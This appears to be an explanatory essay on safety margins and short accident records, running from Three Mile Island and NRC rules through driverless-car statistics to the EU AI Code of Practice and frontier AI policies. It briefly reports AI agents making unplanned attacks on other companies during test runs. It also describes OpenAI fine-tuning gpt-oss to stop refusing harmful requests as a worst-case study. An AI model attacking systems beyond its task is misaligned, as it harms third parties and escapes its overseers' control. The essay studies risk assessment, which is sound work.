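The designers of Three Mile Island had prepared for a much more dramatic accident than the one that happened. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), regulators and companies had naturally asked what the worst equipment failure was, and settled on the break of a huge pipe. They came to believe that if a plant could survive this, they need not worry about "less important" accidents. But a large break happens so fast that the equipment has to respond automatically, whereas a small leak gives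 people time to intervene and possibly make things worse. The single-failure rule covered a pump that did not start, but not operators turning down the flow from pumps that were working.

Pigford, a member of the commission, pointed out in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that analysts had already studied and predicted accidents of this type. The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies but, given its approach to licensing, had mostly not considered them important. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, and General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps. Engineers had used the list of chosen accidents to decide which of these warnings mattered.

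The accident was close to what the 1962 siting rule had told applicants to imagine, a badly melted core inside an intact, slightly leaky building. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. The pipe break was a poor model because it specified a cause, whereas the siting rule specified only the damage and so remained useful when the damage came about in an unexpected way. This is a good reason to postulate harmful states as well as stories about how they arise, although, as the China syndrome showed, the barrier that is supposed to contain the damage must be able to do so.

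The word "credible" caused trouble throughout because it was supposed to mean "likely enough to matter" but also came to mean "something we can feasibly design for". A melted core counted as credible as long as the containment was expected to hold it. When experts found that the containment might not, the AEC concentrated on arguing that the core would not melt. The best remedy on offer was the modest one of explaining such judgements. At a meeting in 1973, the AEC heard a complaint about the severe accidents it dismissed as incredible: "they should tell the world why they think so." If a regulator records each excluded accident, with the probability and evidence behind the decision, other people can at least object.

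### An airliner flown into a reactor

American regulators are now having this argument about a deliberate airliner crash into a nuclear plant, which has never happened. Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft and to include features that limit the damage with less reliance on operators. It classed the event as beyond design basis, and the requirement as an enhancement beyond the "adequate protection" that the law demands. The NRC calculated the rule's costs but not its benefits, and named "improvement in knowledge" as the main benefit.

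*The Sunset Rule* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026), which took effect on 8 April 2026, gives the requirement an end date of 8 April 2027. The NRC can extend the requirement by up to five years at a time, after inviting public comment on its costs and benefits. The rule follows an executive order of April 2025 on putting expiry dates into energy regulations. The NRC first tried to add the date in December 2025, but withdrew the change after receiving critical submissions from three private citizens, the states of Nevada and New York, and the Institute for Policy Integrity. It added the date after considering their objections.

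| Objection | The NRC's answer |
|---|---|
| Ending the requirement could weaken safety. | It was never necessary for adequate protection, and applicants must still consider aircraft hazards when choosing a site. |
| The existing rule on beyond-design-basis events concerns natural hazards and the response afterwards, not the original design. | That rule also covers fires and explosions from aircraft impacts, though its aims are slightly different. |
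| The NRC relied on Part 53, its new licensing rules, before they were final. | Part 53 illustrates how thinking has changed, and the final version omits the aircraft assessment. |
| Owners could remove protective features. | They could, but only after evaluating the effect on safety. |
| The NRC has done no proper cost-benefit analysis. | It will do one before it removes the requirement. |

The objectors have the stronger argument about design, because emergency crews can fight a fire after a crash but can't thicken a wall. The NRC plausibly claims that airport security and reinforced cockpit doors have made attacks much less likely, but it gives no probability.

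In 2009 the NRC was considering large reactors whose thick containments already gave good protection, so the main expense was the assessment itself. Some newer designs may have no comparable containment, and the NRC expects that protecting them would cost far more. But the lack of a thick containment, which raises the cost, also leaves a reactor more exposed to a crash. The NRC replies that smaller plants and safer designs at least partly make up for this.

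The NRC could make progress on the promised analysis without estimating the probability of an attack. Protection that cost $20 million and would prevent a $100 billion loss (both invented figures) would be worth buying if the chance of an attack over the plant's life were above 1 in 5,000. The NRC would then have to explain why it thought the chance was lower.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

AI developers also choose accidents by judgement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to write risk scenarios in advance. These scenarios tend to have a clear cause, such as a novice who asks a model for help with a dangerous virus. A clear cause makes them easier to test but also exposes them to the same weakness as the large pipe break.

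OpenAI came closer to the 1962 siting rule before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. Testing only the released version would miss what an attacker could turn it into, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model towards misuse themselves, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They released none of these versions.

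OpenAI's policy sets a capability threshold called "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Overall, the retrained models scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In biology, they were roughly level with the best existing open-weight models, or slightly ahead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

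### A bound or a sample

The study deals well with the loss of the model's safeguards. The researchers cut refusals to nearly zero, so an attacker could hardly reduce them further. Like the siting rule's assumption of a melted core, the assumption that the safeguards have failed doesn't depend on how they failed, so nobody has to predict which attack will work.

Capability has no such stopping point. One team's best result is only a lower bound on the worst case, because someone else may do better. To treat it as an upper bound, OpenAI must also claim that no attacker will do better.

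Some evidence supports that claim. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few attackers could match, and some of their training data required expertise that a novice would lack. They also gave the model more computing time by taking the most common of many answers to the same question, but its biology scores did not improve.

But OpenAI made one serious attempt with mostly one family of methods, and others can keep trying for as long as copies of the model exist. If OpenAI tried 20 variants of its training and outsiders later try 80 that are equally good on average, the formula for broken records gives an 80% chance that the best of the 100 is an outsider's. Most outsiders have fewer resources than OpenAI, which lowers that chance, but they can also use newer methods, which raises it. For example, an attacker in December 2026 can apply sixteen months of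 progress to the same model. Outsiders might beat OpenAI only slightly, but the study gives no upper limit on the difference.

It is also unclear how far below the threshold the retrained model was. In outside tests of biological knowledge, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, which it launched three months after o3, as High in biology. If that rating was correct and not just a precaution, the margin was at most the difference in capability between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

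Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain other companies' open models the way they retrained gpt-oss, so their comparison underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This error is on the safe side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The comparison also has a weakness as a rule for releasing models, because if every developer may go slightly beyond the best model already available, small steps can add up to a large one.

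The choice of fields was a judgement too. OpenAI's policy also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from High and that further training would not bring it much closer. They may well have been right, but the study doesn't test it. OpenAI's standard is to cover a "reasonable range" of feasible ways to modify the model, not everything an attacker might do. Deciding what is "reasonable" takes judgement, much as deciding what was "credible" did for reactors. OpenAI could repeat the study every year with the latest methods, but if the model then crossed the threshold, the company could not withdraw it.

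## What a short accident-free record can show

OpenAI retrained its own model to find out in advance how much harm others could do with it. More often, developers put a system to use and, if no accidents occur, argue that it is safe. They can make this argument without listing possible accidents or explaining how the system works, which makes it attractive for AI. Its strength depends mainly on the length of the record.

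### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

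p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That bound is about 3% after a hundred trials and 0.3% after a thousand. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that the system is safe. Calculating that probability also requires stating how probable it was, before the trials, that the system was safe.

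Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate the chance of failure for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system. After a time T without failure, the chance of a failure within a further time L is L/(T + L), the same as the chance that a new event will break a record. After one failure-free year, this observer should put the chance of a second failure-free year at only 50%.

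### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known safety requirement for airliners is that a critical system should cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

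By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to accumulate that many hours.

Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The two researchers then looked for shortcuts.

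Testers could extrapolate from debugging, since a program fails less often as they remove its faults. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would reach the goal after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth finding. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

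Designers could also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours, but if they aren't, joint failures could happen as often as about once in 100 hours. Researchers tested independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are difficult, so several teams get them wrong. As with the reactor safeguards that shared a manufacturing defect, someone has to measure how often the versions fail together, and that takes as long as testing the whole system.

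Bridge builders can make up for a short record by building for heavier loads than they expect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software designers usually can't, because software has no clear equivalent of load. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, which need not be extreme, so a safety factor of 1.5 has no obvious meaning for a program.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They found that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but that testers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the simulation and the program that marks the answers. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, though many people had assumed they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much failure-free running its owners can afford.

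### Driverless cars

Road accidents are common enough for a record to be more useful. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how long the record would have to be. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the time, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

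Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected last December that testing need not be limited to 100 cars. By his figures, 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was addressing a different question. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test drives could justify putting large numbers of the cars on the roads, and Jones's 100,000 cars would already be there. Collecting evidence faster exposes more people to the risk before anyone knows how large it is. That may still be the right choice, because a long delay also leads to more deaths if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers.

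Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence, because even the 95% upper limit on the rate, about 7.8 crashes over that distance, is only about a seventh of the human figure. The count leaves out any crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report in time.

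*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) checks an earlier part of the record, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

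Waymo draws no conclusion about deaths alone, because it has not driven far enough. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would only just give 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes.

### A fault that a whole fleet shares

These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. This is reasonable for ordinary crashes, since a collision in Phoenix does not make another in Atlanta more likely. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge that it may not hold. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption and finds that failures in close succession require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

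Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but the cars in a driverless fleet all run the same software, so a faulty update could make thousands of them ignore red lights on the same morning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

For a fault of this kind, each update counts as one trial. If a hypothetical company has sent out 50 updates without a fleet-wide accident, the rule of three shows only that the chance of one is below about 6% per update, even if its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

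Rare accidents can outweigh common ones. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars prevents five ordinary deaths a year but has a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that kills 1,000 people. The fault then causes ten deaths a year on average, twice as many as the fleet prevents. Yet the fleet has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without such an accident, and in that case the published statistics will show a clear improvement on human drivers.

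### Counting what is known beforehand

Before engineers put a car on the road, they inspect the design, run simulations and test the brakes. Zhao and colleagues have a method, called conservative Bayesian inference, for taking what the engineers learn into account without exaggerating it.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Engineers rarely have grounds for so much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the details they invent can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and their method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence in the claim the engineers want to make.

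In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the engineers want to show that the car is at least as safe as a human. In the worst case for a death-free record, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that doesn't is only slightly worse than a human driver, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. Each death-free mile then favours the good car slightly. After n such miles, the odds that the car is good have grown by a factor of

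e^((p − ε)n),

where p is the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and ε is the goal, a hundredth of that. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Engineers who start at 90% have odds of 9 to 1, so they need a factor of 19/9, or 2.1. The logarithm of 2.1 is about 0.75, and dividing it by p − ε gives 69 million miles.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Odds | Factor needed to reach 19 to 1 | Death-free miles needed |
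|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |

Engineers who start at 50% confidence need almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Those who start at 90% need only a quarter of it, but they have to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety system that backs up the machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and the 90% is hard to defend without something similar.

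Suppose engineers start out 90% confident that a car meets its safety goal and want to show that its death rate is below about 4 per billion miles. They need about 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. After a death, the worst-case distribution changes to one in which a car that meets the goal is nearly perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. That may be too harsh on a car that was merely unlucky, but engineers who have stated only their 90% confidence have given no reason to rule out this distribution.

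### When the software changes

The 69 million miles apply to one version of the car on unchanging roads. Waymo's published record pools miles from many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each release to give reliable statistics. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but Waymo relies on a separate assessment to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

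Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a correction can make software worse, with no limit to how much worse. Strigini makes a similar point about aircraft. Regulators can see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be like the others or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

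Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and engineers want the same 95% confidence in the new version. If they are certain the new version is no worse, they need no more miles. If they are 99% confident of that, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million more.

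The last figure is more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the engineers started with 90% confidence that the old version met its goal but have made no such claim about the new one. They have said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If they can justify a separate claim about the new version, they should use it, which would reduce the miles required.

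This is a serious problem for frontier AI models, because developers build each model to be more capable than the last. Greater capability may make a model more reliable at ordinary tasks but more dangerous if someone misuses it, so "no worse" may be true of one kind of harm and false of another. If the developer has 90% confidence in the old model but is only 10% confident that the new one is no worse, the method gives no confidence in the new one. More testing doesn't help in that case, because the developer's stated beliefs allow for the new model being just over the limit.

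A developer might instead argue that its methods are reliable because all its earlier models were safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer with no other knowledge: after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would therefore justify about 92% confidence that the eleventh is safe, if it is the same kind of product as the others.

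Even a large number of accident-free requests can give little assurance about a heavily used model. Suppose a model has answered a billion requests without contributing to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 3 in a billion per request. If people send ten billion similar requests the next year, up to 30 catastrophes would be consistent with the record.

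### How standards deal with unknown hazards

Since nobody can demonstrate very low failure rates by testing, safety standards mostly regulate how engineers work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a tension in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. One part highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, and another acknowledges that it can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

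Aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement doesn't cover software faults. Engineers instead follow a prescribed development process for software, with stricter checks where a failure would be worse. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaces a proof that nobody can give with a method that is known to be insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby find no modern aircraft accident caused by software that failed to meet its requirements, which suggests that the process works well in practice. But engineers could read and check the software in those aircraft line by line, which they can't do with a trained neural network.

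ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for automated driving and driver assistance, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce known hazards by improving the design, and look for unknown ones through varied test drives, simulation and monitoring of cars in use. They must then argue that the hazards they haven't found are rare enough.

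A simple method devised by the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing can be used to estimate how often unknown situations will occur. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If test cars have met 1,000 hazardous situations, and 20 kinds occurred only once, the next one has about a 2% chance of being a new kind. The method doesn't estimate how bad the new kinds will be.

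The first United Nations regulation on automated driving, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane. It requires active systems to cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. This wording has the same weakness as "credible" did in reactor licensing, because someone has to decide what is foreseeable.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a component may operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and monitor whether the component is operating outside them. The guidance covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and the agency left more autonomous systems for later.

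*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of frontier AI have no comparable standard for how much assurance is enough. The paper examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for the claim that a model could not give serious help to cyberattackers. That part had seven components, and all had to hold. For 95% confidence in all seven together, the developer would need 99.3% confidence in each, which Barrett and colleagues think would be very hard to reach. Independent arguments for the same claim would lower that requirement.

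### Records that only survivors can write

Unlike Waymo's crashes, an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was. They apply the argument to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

Suppose that a certain disaster had a 50% chance of happening in some period, and that it kills everyone nine times out of ten. Out of 100 planets, 50 have the disaster and 5 of those survive it, which leaves 55 planets with people on them. Only 5 of the 55, or 9%, find traces of the disaster in their past, although its true probability was 50%. If P is the probability of the disaster and Q is the chance that it kills everyone, the survivors' records understate the probability by a factor of

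(1 − PQ)/(1 − Q),

which is 5.5 here. As Q approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. If the disaster always kills everyone, every surviving planet has a clean record, however dangerous its history was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The calculation includes only the planets that survived, so it ignores the evidence that survival itself provides. Someone who survives a firing squad because all twelve good marksmen missed could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to think that they missed on purpose.

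With the same numbers, the chance that a planet both survives and has a clean record is 1 − P, or 50%, because any planet with a clean record must have survived. This chance doesn't depend on Q. A clean record is therefore half as likely as on a planet where the disaster cannot happen, and the same would be true if the disaster killed nobody. After ten such periods it is about 1,000 times less likely, so survivors with a clean record have good evidence that the danger was small.

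Thomas's argument is stronger if people may treat their own existence as evidence. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence allow this only in part or not at all, and under those theories some of the anthropic shadow remains. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the collider argument rests on a similar concern about survivors.

For advanced AI, the shortness of the record matters more than this dispute. ChatGPT was launched four years ago, and no AI system has wiped out humanity since. Even if we assume that there is no anthropic shadow and that the systems haven't changed, the exact formula behind the rule of three only puts the risk below 53% a year, with 95% confidence.

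## What AI rules and company policies require

Regulators and companies have had to write rules for AI even though nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a record of safe use. One of these rules, in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, explicitly calls for a safety margin. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

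The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others must show this another way. The 21 full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The AI Act's own list of duties does not mention a margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the relevant article as four duties for developers of the most advanced models: evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The EU's Joint Research Centre lists the four systemic risks that the Code identifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,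 and loss of control.

### The margin in Measure 4.1

The margin appears in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), in a provision called Measure 4.1. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the text, which sets out roughly this procedure:

1. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
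2. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier.
3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".
4. It goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the answer is yes.

The margin must be "appropriate" and must account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. A model may become more capable after the company has assessed it, the assessment may have missed some of the model's abilities, and someone may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

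This covers much more than Criterion 2, the American rule for nuclear plants, whose margin allows only for faults in the historical data. It is closer to Hansson's list of what a safety factor has to absorb. It also allows for safeguards that fail, whereas the AEC assumed that the containment would stay intact. Its main omission is harm from unknown mechanisms. A company could allow for all three kinds of uncertainty about biological weapons and still have no margin against a harm it never identified as a systemic risk.

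The Code doesn't specify the margin's size or unit. It describes the margin only as "appropriate", whereas aircraft designers and toxicologists have fixed factors to work with. The Code also lets companies express a risk as a probability, a score or a label such as "moderate". A company that uses labels could stay one label below the limit, but the size of that margin would depend on how broadly it defined each label.

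A margin on each risk does not guarantee a margin on the overall risk either. Suppose a company accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year for each of the four risks. If the risks were independent, the overall chance would be about 4 in 10,000. To keep the overall chance to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to cut each risk to about 1 in 40,000 before adding any allowance for error.

The most useful part of Measure 4.1 for choosing a number may be the phrase "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company could compare its earlier assessments with what its models later turned out to do, and make the margin at least as large as its worst mistake. This method has the same weakness as designing for the worst flood on record, which is that the next one may be larger. After ten assessments, the chance that the next error is the largest so far is 1 in 11, even if models have not become harder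 to assess.

### How long the margin has to last

A signatory must update its report on a leading model at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or one of a few other exceptions applies. It must also repeat the full assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the earlier assessment. The margin for later improvements therefore has to last only until the next assessment, not for decades as a dike's does. A company that publishes a model's parameters needs a longer-lasting margin, because it can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

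Two other provisions add some time to the margin. A company must act if a risk is likely to become unacceptable "soon". It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories and the Commission discussed such forecasts at the third meeting of their joint taskforce. With a forecast like this, a company could at least measure its margin in months.

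Measure 7.2 requires the company to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, why it considers the risks acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also give the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions resemble a statement of the design basis, since the regulator can see from them which situations the company's safety claim does not cover. A company acting in good faith can send its full report up to 15 business days late, but its interim report must already contain this information.

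The AI Office receives the report almost unredacted, while the public gets only a summary, when the Code requires one. Outsiders therefore have little chance to compare the margins companies report.

Leaving out the number is defensible, because the drafters had no agreed unit for it and a figure based on 2025 tests would have gone out of date quickly. Criterion 2 gives no number either, and American regulators have worked with it for decades. But they could compare an applicant's flood estimate with measurements and with other sites on the same coast. The AI Office has much less to compare with, so a company can report a very small margin and call it appropriate. The reporting duty could gradually change this. Once the AI Office has a dozen reports, it can ask the company with the smallest margin to explain why its margin is smaller than the others.

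### What the AI Office has enforced

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models, it can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

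The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, the lawyer who wrote it, represents AI providers and describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. That week, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests as the EU's first step to enforce the Act, a few weeks after several cybersecurity incidents at large AI laboratories.

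Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Mondaq does not list safety margins among the topics, though a question about safety could easily lead to them. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so they do not show that a company broke the rules.

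In September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

According to cash.ch, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their software had made unplanned attacks on other companies during test runs. These incidents expose a weakness in the Code's timing. A signatory must complete its full assessment, including the margin, before it puts a model on the market. It must also keep assessing risks during development, but it may use lighter tests until the results show that more thorough ones are needed. A model could therefore cause damage during testing before anyone has worked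 out the margin.

### Thresholds in company policies

Most large developers had policies with capability thresholds before the Code existed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds such thresholds in nine companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several of these policies with Measure 4.1. Companies often revise their policies, so the table shows only how they stood in late 2025.

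| Company | Thresholds | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two levels for weapons and two for automated AI research | Stronger safeguards, though Anthropic had not yet defined those for the higher levels |
| OpenAI | "High" for more danger from known kinds of threat, "Critical" for new kinds | Safeguards at High, a halt to development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse and AI research, with exploratory ones for manipulation and misalignment | A plan to reduce the risk, or no deployment until the company has dealt with it |
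| Meta | Moderate, high and critical, by how far a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe | Release, no release, or a stop to development |
| xAI | Fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, and under 50% dishonesty on a test called MASK | No specific safeguards tied to the figures |

Almost all these thresholds are descriptions in words, and the companies did not explain how they chose them. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. The Future of Life Institute also found no clear link between the descriptions and the tests that would show whether a model matched them. A company can't measure how close a model is to a threshold if it hasn't decided which test score corresponds to that threshold.

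xAI's figures are measurable but have other problems. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, and each rewording of a question has the same independent chance, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of at least one answer. The figure also describes how often the model refuses, whereas the Code wants tiers based on what it can do. A model that knows little about weapons and answers every question may be harmless, while one that knows a great deal may be dangerous even if it refuses 19 times out of 20.

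The Joint Research Centre proposes two triggers, one for capability and one for performance on safety tests. This would at least distinguish a model that can't do harm from one that can but usually refuses.

### Early warnings and dangers that nobody can rule out

Companies have used two devices that work as safety margins. One is a warning that comes before a model reaches the dangerous threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured the distance to that threshold in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The company tested its models after every fourfold increase and designed the tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. In the worst case, a model would just miss the warning at one test and have four times the effective compute at the next, leaving it a factor of 6/4, or 1.5,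 below the threshold. Airliners have the same safety factor, but engineers chose it after long experience with aircraft, while Anthropic had no experience with dangerous models.

Google DeepMind has used "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. The alert is supposed to go off if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, although the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. The alert gave the company time to prepare.

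The other device is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It released the model with stronger safeguards and called this a precaution. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it did.

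The rule gives a larger margin when the company knows less. If a model scores 5 points below a threshold, the company can rule out the danger with a test that is accurate to within 3 points, but not with one whose error could be 10 points. The NRC's draft guide would treat poorly known hazards in much the same way. Nobody has to choose the margin separately, and a company that applies the rule honestly gains nothing by testing carelessly.

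The difficulty is that the company decides when it has ruled out a danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will, and that small changes to the prompt can change the results. The gap between what a test shows and what a model can do is called the elicitation gap. A company that overlooks these problems will understate its margin of error and clear the model.

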